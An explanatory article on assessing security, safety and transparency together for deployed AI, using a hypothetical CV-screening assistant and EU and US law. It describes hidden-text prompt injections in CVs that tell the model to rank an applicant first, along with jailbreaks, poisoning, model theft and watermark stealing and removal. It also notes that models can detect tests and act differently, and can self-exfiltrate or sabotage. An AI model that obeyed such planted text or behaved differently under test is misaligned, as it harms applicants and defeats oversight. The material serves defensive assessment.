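# Assessing Security Attacks, Safety Risks and Transparency Duties Together in Deployed AI Systems

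## Three duties that fall on one AI system

An organisation that sells or runs an AI system has to answer three questions about it: whether an attacker can subvert it, what harm it may do with or without an attacker, and what the organisation must tell others about it. Different professions developed the methods for each question, and in many organisations separate departments still do the work. This division has become awkward with AI because a single document given to a system can raise all three questions at once, and one test often provides evidence for more than one answer. A combined assessment attempts to do this work together and in a set order.

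One example is a recruitment assistant that a company builds on a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) rented from another firm. The assistant reads CVs, ranks the applicants for each post and answers their questions by chat. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page on the EU's main AI law, lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, meaning one that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The page also says that in hiring it may be impossible to find out why a system reached its result, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect.

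### Safety, security and transparency duties

Safety means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm to people or their surroundings, whether or not an attacker is involved. Its methods come from safety engineering, which studies how aircraft, power stations and chemical plants fail in normal operation. Harm includes more than injury. An applicant who loses a job because the system's ranking marks down career breaks has also been harmed, and their right to equal treatment may have been breached.

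Security is a system's resistance to deliberate attacks on its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Outsiders should not be able to read or alter anything without permission, or disable the system. Information security developed to protect computers and networks, and its practitioners assume an opponent who has a goal and adapts to the defences in place.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes the number, and a mismatch reveals the damage. The checksum is useless against an eavesdropper, Eve, even though she might damage the message in the same way, because she can compute a new checksum to match her changes. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key which only she and Bob hold. Lin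 and colleagues reserve the word "safety" for unintended harm, a narrower sense than the one above, and the boundary remains in dispute. A system can have either property without the other. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system may protect its data well but give biased diagnoses.

A transparency duty is an obligation to tell users, customers, regulators or the public something about an AI system. These duties come from consumer and product law, under which sellers label goods, warn of dangers and supply instructions. The EU AI Act shares that law's vocabulary. The terms defined in Article 3 include "placing on the market", "instructions for use", "recall" and "CE marking", the mark that manufacturers already put on toys and electrical goods. Lawyers and compliance officers usually handle transparency duties, working from documents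 that set out who must receive which statement, when, and in what form. They depend on the other two professions for the content, because a statement about a system's accuracy, for example, is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

### Models, systems and the firms behind them

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, including its data, tools, filters and users. The rented model in the example only takes in text and returns text. The recruitment assistant also includes a parser that extracts text from PDFs, the company's scoring instruction, a database of applicants, a chat window, a filter on the chat's answers and a recruiter who reads the ranking. Changing any of these parts may change how the assistant behaves, even if the model stays the same.

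The law assigns duties by role. Under *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for purposes other than private ones. In the example, the firm that trained the model is the model's provider, and the company that built the assistant is the system's provider. The company also uses the assistant to hire staff, so it is also the deployer. If it licensed the assistant to other employers, they would become deployers and the company would remain the provider. Applicants hold neither role, although the ranking affects them most.

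Knowledge about the system is split along the same chain. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. A weakness in one widely used model can therefore affect many products, and each product adds its own openings for attack, such as access to private files. The model firm has never seen the company's scoring instruction, and the company doesn't know how the model was trained, so neither can assess the assistant properly without information from the other.

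### Why a system in use differs from a model in a laboratory

A laboratory test typically runs a fixed version of a model on a fixed set of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. Some models were trained on the test questions, and many tests cover only a narrow set of tasks. The report also cites a finding that inserting irrelevant information into a mathematics problem can significantly lower a model's accuracy, and CVs contain a lot of irrelevant information too.

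Live data also include inputs that no tester planned for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran two hidden-text detectors over 83,277 CVs from a hiring platform. Only 62,029 of the CVs got a valid result from both. The other quarter dropped out for reasons unrelated to attack, mainly because one detector ran out of time on unusually long documents, some of more than twenty pages, with tables and several columns.

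An error can do more harm when the assistant has tools. A recruiter can still catch a bad result if the assistant only ranks applicants, but an assistant that can also send rejections and book interviews acts on the result before anyone reads it. Users also do unexpected things, such as asking the chat about visa rules or a disability, or pasting in a whole job advertisement.

Earlier test results no longer describe the current system if the model firm replaces its model with a newer version or the company rewords its scoring instruction. Results also depend heavily on how testers configure a system. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors drew up around a meeting in May 2026, recommends that evaluation reports record the system's version, its environment, the task, how testers drew out the behaviour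 and the criterion for success. It also notes that some advanced models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, which weakens the evidence from even a careful laboratory trial.

### The main kinds of attack

Prompt injection exploits the fact that the operator's instructions and outside material reach the model as one stretch of text. An attacker hides instructions in the outside material, and the system follows them against the operator's wishes. Specialists call the attack indirect when the instructions arrive in a web page or a document, such as a CV.

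A jailbreak is user input that makes a model do something its safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, were meant to prevent. An applicant might try one in the chat window to get abusive or dangerous text under the company's name.

In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, so the model learns something false or misbehaves when a particular trigger appears. The company would be exposed to this attack if it trained the assistant further on old CVs and hiring outcomes that outsiders could tamper with.

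In model theft, also called model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its design or build an imitation that performs about as well. Vassilev and colleagues observe that theft is often a step towards other attacks, because knowing how a model works internally makes stronger attacks possible.

Attackers can also extract private data. Some prompts cause a model to repeat passages from its training data, and statistical methods can reveal whether that data included a particular person's record. For the recruitment assistant, the more immediate worry is that an attacker might use the chat to get information from the applicant database.

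### One hidden instruction, three teams

An applicant can add a line of white text to the white page of a CV, telling the screening model to rank them first. A recruiter who opens the file sees nothing unusual, but the parser extracts the hidden line with the rest of the text and passes it to the model alongside the company's own instruction. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of defences for CV screening, treats this as an unusually clear case of indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls the entire document. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models.

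Applicants do this, though seldom in exactly this form. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 real CVs and flagged 2,030, about 1%, as containing hidden injected text. They regard the figure as a lower bound, but their own manual check found that roughly 14 in every 100 flags were false alarms, so it is safer to read it as "about 1%" than as a minimum. More than nine in ten of the flagged CVs hid skills or experience without any command, which some applicants were already doing in 2019, before screening by language model was common. That leaves only about 140 CVs with an outright instruction, or one in 1,400 of those searched.

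Such an instruction can raise an applicant's ranking. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two models a job description for an IT support specialist and pools of ten invented CVs to rank. Five applicants had ten years' experience and five had five years. The researchers added a sentence to one CV telling the model to class that applicant as superior to all others, whatever the CV contained. When the applicant was one of the less experienced five, the CV rose by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Only four other applicants were equally inexperienced, so a rise of 6.5 places means passing people with twice the experience.

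The advantage shrank towards zero as more applicants used the trick. Both models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and the trial used a single job and a crude measure of merit. The experiment shows how the harm comes about but cannot show how often it would occur in a given company.

The same event looks different from each desk:

| | Security team | Safety team | Compliance team |
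|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | An outsider steered the system: a loss of integrity | A better-qualified applicant lost a place | The company may have treated applicants unequally in a high-risk use |
| First question | How did the text get in, and what else could it reach? | How many rankings are wrong, and does this also happen without an attacker? | Whom must the company tell, and is its description of the assistant still true? |
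| Likely response | Strip hidden text; limit the assistant's tools | Rank again; have a person check close cases | Correct the documents; notify those entitled to know |

Each response can undermine another team's work. Suppose the security team rejects every CV in which its detector finds hidden text. The false alarms that Zhang and colleagues examined included decorative words in a background colour and watermark fragments left by conversion software. Honest applicants with such files would be rejected, probably without ever learning why. The safety team would call that a new hazard, and the compliance team would have to consider what to tell those applicants.

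A ranking can be unfair without an attack. The model may favour one style of writing or penalise applicants from an unfamiliar university, and a search for hidden text would not reveal this. Even if the assistant is secure and fair, the company must still tell applicants that they are chatting with an AI.

### The steps of a combined assessment

1. Establish the duties. The company works out who is provider and who is deployer, whether the use is high-risk, and what the law requires it to prove and to tell. The answers determine what evidence the later steps have to produce.
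2. Analyse the risks together. One list holds both hazards, the conditions in which the system can cause harm, and threats, the possible deliberate acts against it. The penalty for career breaks and the white text in the CV both belong on it.
3. Test adversarially. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make the system fail on purpose, as an attacker or a careless user might. They submit doctored CVs, and also honest ones in awkward formats.
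4. Estimate the risk. Tests yield an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim in a given test. *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a success rate alone gives neither. Assessors have to add how often applicants will try, and what a wrong ranking costs the people below.
5. Decide on release. The company sets out a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the assistant is acceptably safe for its stated use. Whoever holds the authority then releases it, restricts it or holds it back.
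6. Disclose. Applicants learn that they are dealing with an AI, other employers who license the assistant receive instructions for use, and authorities receive the documents they are entitled to. The company also decides which details would mainly help attackers.
7. Handle flaws and incidents after release. Outside researchers may report a weakness privately and publish it after an agreed time for repair, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. If an event is grave enough to count in law as a serious incident, the company must report it. New findings send the assessors back to the second step, as does any substantial update to the model or its tools.

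## What the law requires of the same system

The EU AI Act imposes safety, security and transparency duties in one statute, making it the clearest case of all three applying to one system. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, added two prohibitions and tied the Act more visibly to the EU's cybersecurity law for products. It did not change the articles on risk management, on robustness and cybersecurity, or on the most capable models.

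The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The legislature postponed them to two later dates because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 on disclosure to people |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks for generators that were on the market before August 2026; bans on AI systems that produce intimate imagery without consent or child abuse imagery |
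| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | Product requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices |

Since August 2026, the company has had to make sure applicants know they are chatting with an AI when they use the recruitment assistant. Until December 2027, the Act does not require the company to show that the assistant ranks applicants accurately or resists tampering, although equality and data protection law apply in the meantime.

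Some systems may be exempt from the high-risk rules even after that. Under the amended Article 111, as published in the European Union's Official Journal, the rules apply to a system already in service on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A company that launched its assistant in November 2027 and did not change its design could run it for years without meeting the rules. That would be difficult with a rented model, because suppliers withdraw old models. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance. A replacement model that ranks CVs differently would probably qualify.

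### Risk management, robustness and disclosure

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must revise these estimates when monitoring after release reveals something new. It must eliminate risks through design where technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

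Although Article 9 reads as a safety provision, its reference to "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also covers attacks. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Zhang and colleagues flagged hidden text in about 1% of real CVs, so a company would struggle to argue that the practice is unforeseeable. Its Article 9 file should therefore cover the white text as well as the penalty for career breaks.

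Article 15 separates failures with an attacker from failures without one. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* first requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems. A separate paragraph then requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against these attacks and weaknesses:

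- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which tampers with pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model itself

The list does not mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a CV fits the description of an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. The more natural reading is that the applicant is an unauthorised third party, because permission to upload a CV does not include permission to steer the ranking. A lawyer could object that applicants are authorised because the company invites them to submit CVs. The courts have yet to settle the point, since the rule does not apply to hiring systems until December 2027.

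The requirements of the two paragraphs overlap. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a study of how the legal terms relate to machine learning research, concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. If a tester submits CVs containing stray watermark fragments, and then the same CVs with planted commands, both trials measure how far irrelevant text moves a ranking, and the company can use the results under both paragraphs.

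Article 15 sets no numerical level. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks, and technical standards are not yet finished, so for now a provider has to decide what level is appropriate and defend its choice. It must also declare the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use, which means that customers are told the result of a safety test. If the company tells other employers that the assistant agrees with experienced recruiters in nine comparisons out of ten, it should know whether that figure still holds when some of the CVs contain hidden text.

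Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also guard against biased outputs feeding into later inputs. This rule would apply to the recruitment assistant if the company kept retraining it on the people recruiters hired. An applicant who was hired with the help of hidden text would then become an example of a good candidate, and that one attack would affect how the assistant judged applicants for later vacancies.

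Testing for bias creates a security problem. To find out whether the ranking disadvantages disabled applicants, the company needs to know which applicants are disabled, and data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a allows its use for detecting and correcting bias if other data, such as synthetic data, would not suffice. Among other conditions, the company must pseudonymise the data, strictly control access to it, delete it once the bias is corrected, and not transfer it to other parties. The ban on transfers is awkward for a company that rents its model, since every CV passes through the supplier's servers. The company can keep the disability labels on its own machines and send only the CVs, but some CVs mention a disability.

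Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers of systems that deal directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. *Art. 50 AI Act* on ai-act-law.eu makes an exception where this is obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, certain published texts, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.

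A chat notice that the user is talking to an AI can also fail if the company relies on the model to generate it. The model may omit the notice or, during role-play prompted by a user, generate a reply that identifies it as a human recruiter. A fixed line in the chat window is safer because the model cannot alter it.

### When product certification counts as cybersecurity

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. A manufacturer that sells a high-risk AI system may therefore have to meet cybersecurity requirements under both this Act and the EU AI Act.

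Under new Article 42(3), a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it falls within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the legislature repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

Article 12(1) sets three conditions: the product must meet the essential cybersecurity requirements, the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet the essential requirements for such procedures, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. According to recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights.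 A manufacturer that wants the benefit still has to examine these attacks, but it does not need to produce a second set of evidence for the same point.

The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, which Article 12(1) expressly leaves to the AI Act. A certified assistant could still misread a CV laid out in columns or mark down career breaks, and its provider would have to address both under Articles 9 and 15. The disclosure duties also still apply. The Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements start nine days after the high-risk rules for hiring systems.

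Many AI products cannot use the rule because they run on remote servers. The Commission published guidance on the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that software that users access remotely is regularly outside the Act. For example, Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that the Act covers an app installed on a phone but generally not a web application used only through a browser. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* adds that the Act does not cover software that a firm writes for internal use and never puts on the market.

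If recruiters open the assistant in a browser, the company must therefore prove its cybersecurity under Article 15 directly. If they install it as a program, the Cyber Resilience Act would cover it, along with any remote processing that the program needs in order to work and that the company designed or commissioned. The rented model may still fall outside that Act, because Recital 12 excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, and the supplier trained this model for thousands of customers. The certification might then not cover the model, which is where a hidden instruction takes effect.

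The third condition should close this gap, because the declaration must demonstrate that the AI system has the level of protection Article 15 requires, and a system that follows planted commands does not. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish further guidance on how the two laws interact. In the meantime, a cautious company would test the whole assistant, including the model, whichever route it takes.

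### Bans that depend on the strength of safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. Many image models could produce such material without safeguards, so the new Article 5(1a) limits the ban on marketing a system to two situations.

A provider breaks the law if it markets a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the law if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and correct misuse that comes to light. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the material. Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35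 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

Under Recital 12 of the 2026 regulation, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, limiting use and detecting abuse.

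Two image generators with the same underlying ability may therefore differ in legality. Suppose testers can get one to produce prohibited images in one attempt out of three, simply by rewording the request, and the other in one attempt out of 50,000. The first is very likely unlawful to sell and the second is probably lawful, although the regulation sets no permissible rate. A provider must attack its own safeguards to find out which kind it has, so whether the product may be on the market depends on the result of a security test.

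Much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Rewording a prompt or switching language is plainly not one. Retraining a downloadable model until it stops refusing presumably is, but people then share the altered files, which others can use without any technical skill. Under the recital, corrective measures depend on what is reasonable given how the provider released the system, including open release. This leaves open how much a provider must do about copies it no longer controls.

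The tests themselves may be illegal, because someone who checks whether a system produces child abuse material may end up creating some. Under Recital 13, the new ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming and evaluation, provided that national law supplies a defence. A provider with testers in several countries must check the criminal law of each, and may have to use harmless substitutes that give weaker evidence.

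The recruitment assistant needs only text. If the rented model can also generate images, the company should switch that function off, because otherwise this whole analysis would apply to a function nobody needs.

### Content marks that must survive attack

Under Article 50(2), the machine-readable marks on generated content must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The marks are meant to inform people, but anyone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph has a reason to remove them. The provider must therefore test the marks against attacks to show that it has met this transparency duty.

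Providers have several ways to mark content. They can attach a signed record of origin to the file, which disappears when someone takes a screenshot. They can alter an image's pixels in a pattern too faint to see. For text, they can bias the model's choice of words. In a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret rule selects a favoured part of the vocabulary afresh at each step. The model then leans towards favoured tokens, which are words or parts of words. A detector that knows the rule counts them and computes

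z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of favoured ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the rule favours. Unmarked text scores above about 4.3 only once in 100,000 cases.

A weaker mark takes a longer text to detect. For example, if the rule favours a quarter of the vocabulary, a 60-token reply would contain about 15 favoured tokens by chance. If half its tokens are favoured, the detector counts 30, which gives a z of about 4.5, and it detects the mark. If someone then rewords the reply until only 30% of its tokens are favoured, z falls to 0.9, which is indistinguishable from ordinary writing. At that lower share, the text would need about 1,500 tokens to reach a z of 4.5 again.

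Experiments support this. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) found that after people paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed 800 tokens on average, roughly 600 words, to recognise it at the same strict error rate. The assistant's chat replies are only a few sentences long, so a watermark of this kind would seldom survive rewriting. This would do little harm, because the applicant already knows where the reply came from.

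Deliberate attacks do more damage to watermarks than paraphrasing does. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev queried a watermarked model and used its answers to approximate the secret watermarking rule. They could then both remove and forge marks for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery matters because Article 50 also requires marking to be reliable, and an attacker who can forge a mark could make a former employer's human-written reference look machine-generated.

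Marks on images have proved no more reliable. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) describes a tool that disturbs the frequency patterns in which robust marks have to sit, without access to the detector or knowledge of the marking method. It cut the detection rate of the most resistant scheme they tested to 43%. The winners of a removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference removed 95.7% of the marks with hardly any visible damage, as Shamshad and colleagues report in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025). These were mostly published research schemes. Commercial marks with secret designs may be harder to remove, or outsiders may have tested them less.

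None of this makes current marks unlawful, because the law requires only as much robustness as is feasible. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, a law firm's account of the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, says that providers should update their solutions as standards evolve. A mark that was acceptable in 2026 could therefore fall short later, even if the product has not changed. The guidelines, which the European Commission (2026) issued on 20 July, also treat detection as a separate obligation. Meeting it can weaken robustness, because anyone with unrestricted use of a detector can keep altering an image until the detector no longer finds the mark.

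The duty to mark also falls on a company that may lack the means to do it. McCann FitzGerald reports that, under the guidelines, Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, so it binds the company that provides the assistant. But the bias towards favoured words must be added while the model is choosing its words, and the model's supplier controls that step. Unless an exception covers the assistant's replies, the company must either use a supplier that offers built-in marking or add a cruder mark itself afterwards.

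### The most capable models in the EU

Some duties attach to the model rather than to any product built on it. The AI Act sets apart general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, and presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 gives their providers four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests
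- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties are broad, so the Commission arranged for independent experts to draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance another way. The code's safety and security chapter concentrates on four risks: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

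Commitment 5 of the Code covers safety mitigations, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring inputs and outputs, and releasing the model first to vetted users. These must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code's examples are jailbreaks and retraining that removes safeguards. The measures must also suit the way the provider releases the model, because someone who downloads it can leave out the provider's filters.

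Commitment 6 covers security mitigations against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The provider first names the opponents it intends to defend against, including outside criminals and its own staff, and then chooses measures to match. Under the Code, the model itself counts as a possible insider that might copy itself out or sabotage the work. Protection must last until the provider publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained network) or securely deletes them.

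This division differs from the one in Article 15. Article 15 would place a jailbreak under cybersecurity because it is a deliberate attack. The Code places it under safety because the attacker obtains dangerous help, and uses "security" for control over who holds the model. An organisation with separate safety and security teams should agree early on who tests jailbreaks, or each may assume that the other does. Evidence gathered for the Code is also only partly useful for Article 15. For example, a supplier's report that its model refuses to help with nerve agents gives the recruitment company no information about hidden text in CVs.

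A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one they could download for free, so protecting it would cost money without reducing systemic risk. As downloadable models improve, more of a firm's older and smaller models become exempt.

The reasoning holds for the risks that the Code addresses but not for those a customer faces. Vassilev and colleagues pointed out that stealing a model enables stronger attacks on it. Someone with a copy of the assistant's model could test thousands of hidden instructions on their own computer and submit only the CV that works best, whether or not a better model is free to download. The exemption also covers only the Code's security commitment, so Commitment 5 and the Article 55 duty to provide adequate cybersecurity still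 apply.

### How American rules differ

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and protect unreleased models from theft.

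SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious criminal conduct or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Ranking job applicants does not come close to meeting this definition. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. A developer therefore has less legal exposure if it follows a weak framework than if it breaches an ambitious one.

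New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition of changes, and the amended text drops that prohibition and closely follows California's definitions and thresholds. New York adds a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Without the prohibition, New York's law, like California's, works mainly through disclosure, whereas Article 55 requires providers to reduce the risk itself.

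Like any threshold based on computation, those in both states exclude a developer that reaches the same capability with less computation. The problem is milder in the EU because the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

Federal arrangements in 2026 rest on agreements and older powers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later,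 so the auditors may be in place before there are agreed standards to audit against.

The government also examines some models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In practice the process has been less voluntary, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

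This lets the federal government stop a release, which neither state can do, but the public cannot see the grounds. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration would not disclose details of the framework. A company that rents one of these models can't treat federal access as evidence about its own product, because it does not know what the officials tested. It may also lose the model at short notice if they object.

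### What the model supplier owes the company

The recruitment company is the provider of a high-risk system, but much of what it has to prove depends on a model it did not make. From 2 December 2027, Article 25(4) requires the company and its supplier to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The article exempts people who release free and open-source tools or components, but not those who release general-purpose models this way.

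The company's agreement with the supplier should support the tests the company has to run. It should require notice before the supplier changes the model, because a change can invalidate earlier results. It should permit the company to attack the model through the assistant, since a supplier's ordinary terms may forbid attempts to break the model's safeguards. It should also require the supplier to disclose known failures that the company could not easily find alone, such as a tendency to obey commands embedded in documents.

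A company that turns a finished general assistant into a hiring tool becomes the provider of the new high-risk system. Amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The company should therefore read the terms of use before it builds anything, because such a statement removes its right to the evidence it needs.

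Two authorities supervise the recruitment assistant and its underlying model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. Under amended Article 75, it alone also supervises most systems whose provider, or another firm in the same group, developed the underlying model. The AI Office would have supervised both the model and the assistant if the model supplier had built and sold the assistant itself. Because another company built the assistant, a national authority supervises it, and a weakness in the model that distorts the assistant's rankings may concern both authorities.

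## Joining hazard analysis and threat modelling

Once the recruitment company knows its duties, it has to list what can go wrong with the assistant. Article 9 of the AI Act supports using a single list, because the foreseeable misuse it covers includes attacks. But safety engineers and security specialists compile their lists in opposite directions. They also disagree about which problems belong to which field, so a problem can end up on neither list because each team leaves it to the other.

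### Where safety ends and security begins

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, using "safety" only for unintended harm. A security problem requires an adversary who exploits a vulnerability to reach an asset, such as the model, its data or the task it performs.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety work, which stops a system from harming its surroundings, from security work, which stops the surroundings from harming the system. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, had already used the same distinction for industrial equipment. If a hacker steers a self-driving car into a pedestrian, the takeover is a security failure and the injury is a safety failure, regardless of what the hacker intended.

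Others use "safety" for both. Lin and colleagues cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which counts preventing the use of AI "for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how researchers validate AI agents, also groups both under safety but counts them separately. Of its 61 safety papers, 23 dealt with functional safety, 29 with attacks and only 9 with both. Translation adds to the confusion. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security.

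The three definitions classify the same events differently:

| Event | By intent | By direction | "Safety" for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant jailbreaks the chat | Security | Security for the broken safeguard, safety for any harm the answer does | Safety |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Security if someone planted them, safety if a clerk slipped | Security for tampering with the data, safety for the bad rankings | Safety |
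| An applicant exploits an unfair ranking | Safety for the bias, security for the exploitation | Mainly safety | Safety |

Jailbreaks show why the split by direction is useful. Critics of jailbreak research have argued that the bomb-making advice attackers extracted from models was too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is worth protecting in its own right, so breaking it is a security failure even if the resulting text does little harm. The same weakness would matter more in a more capable model. Khlaaf, by contrast, classes probing a model for harmful output as safety work and objects to calling it "red teaming". Both can be right, because Qi and colleagues are concerned with whether the safeguard holds, and Khlaaf with the harm the output could cause.

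Intent is also hard to observe. Suppose 200 records in the company's old hiring data are wrongly labelled "rejected". They distort the ranking in the same way whether a clerk made a mistake or an outsider tampered with the file. A company that assigns work by intent would have to find out which happened before it knew which team should respond. Some cases have no clear answer. Qi and colleagues mention, for example, users who feed a system adversarial input out of curiosity or for amusement.

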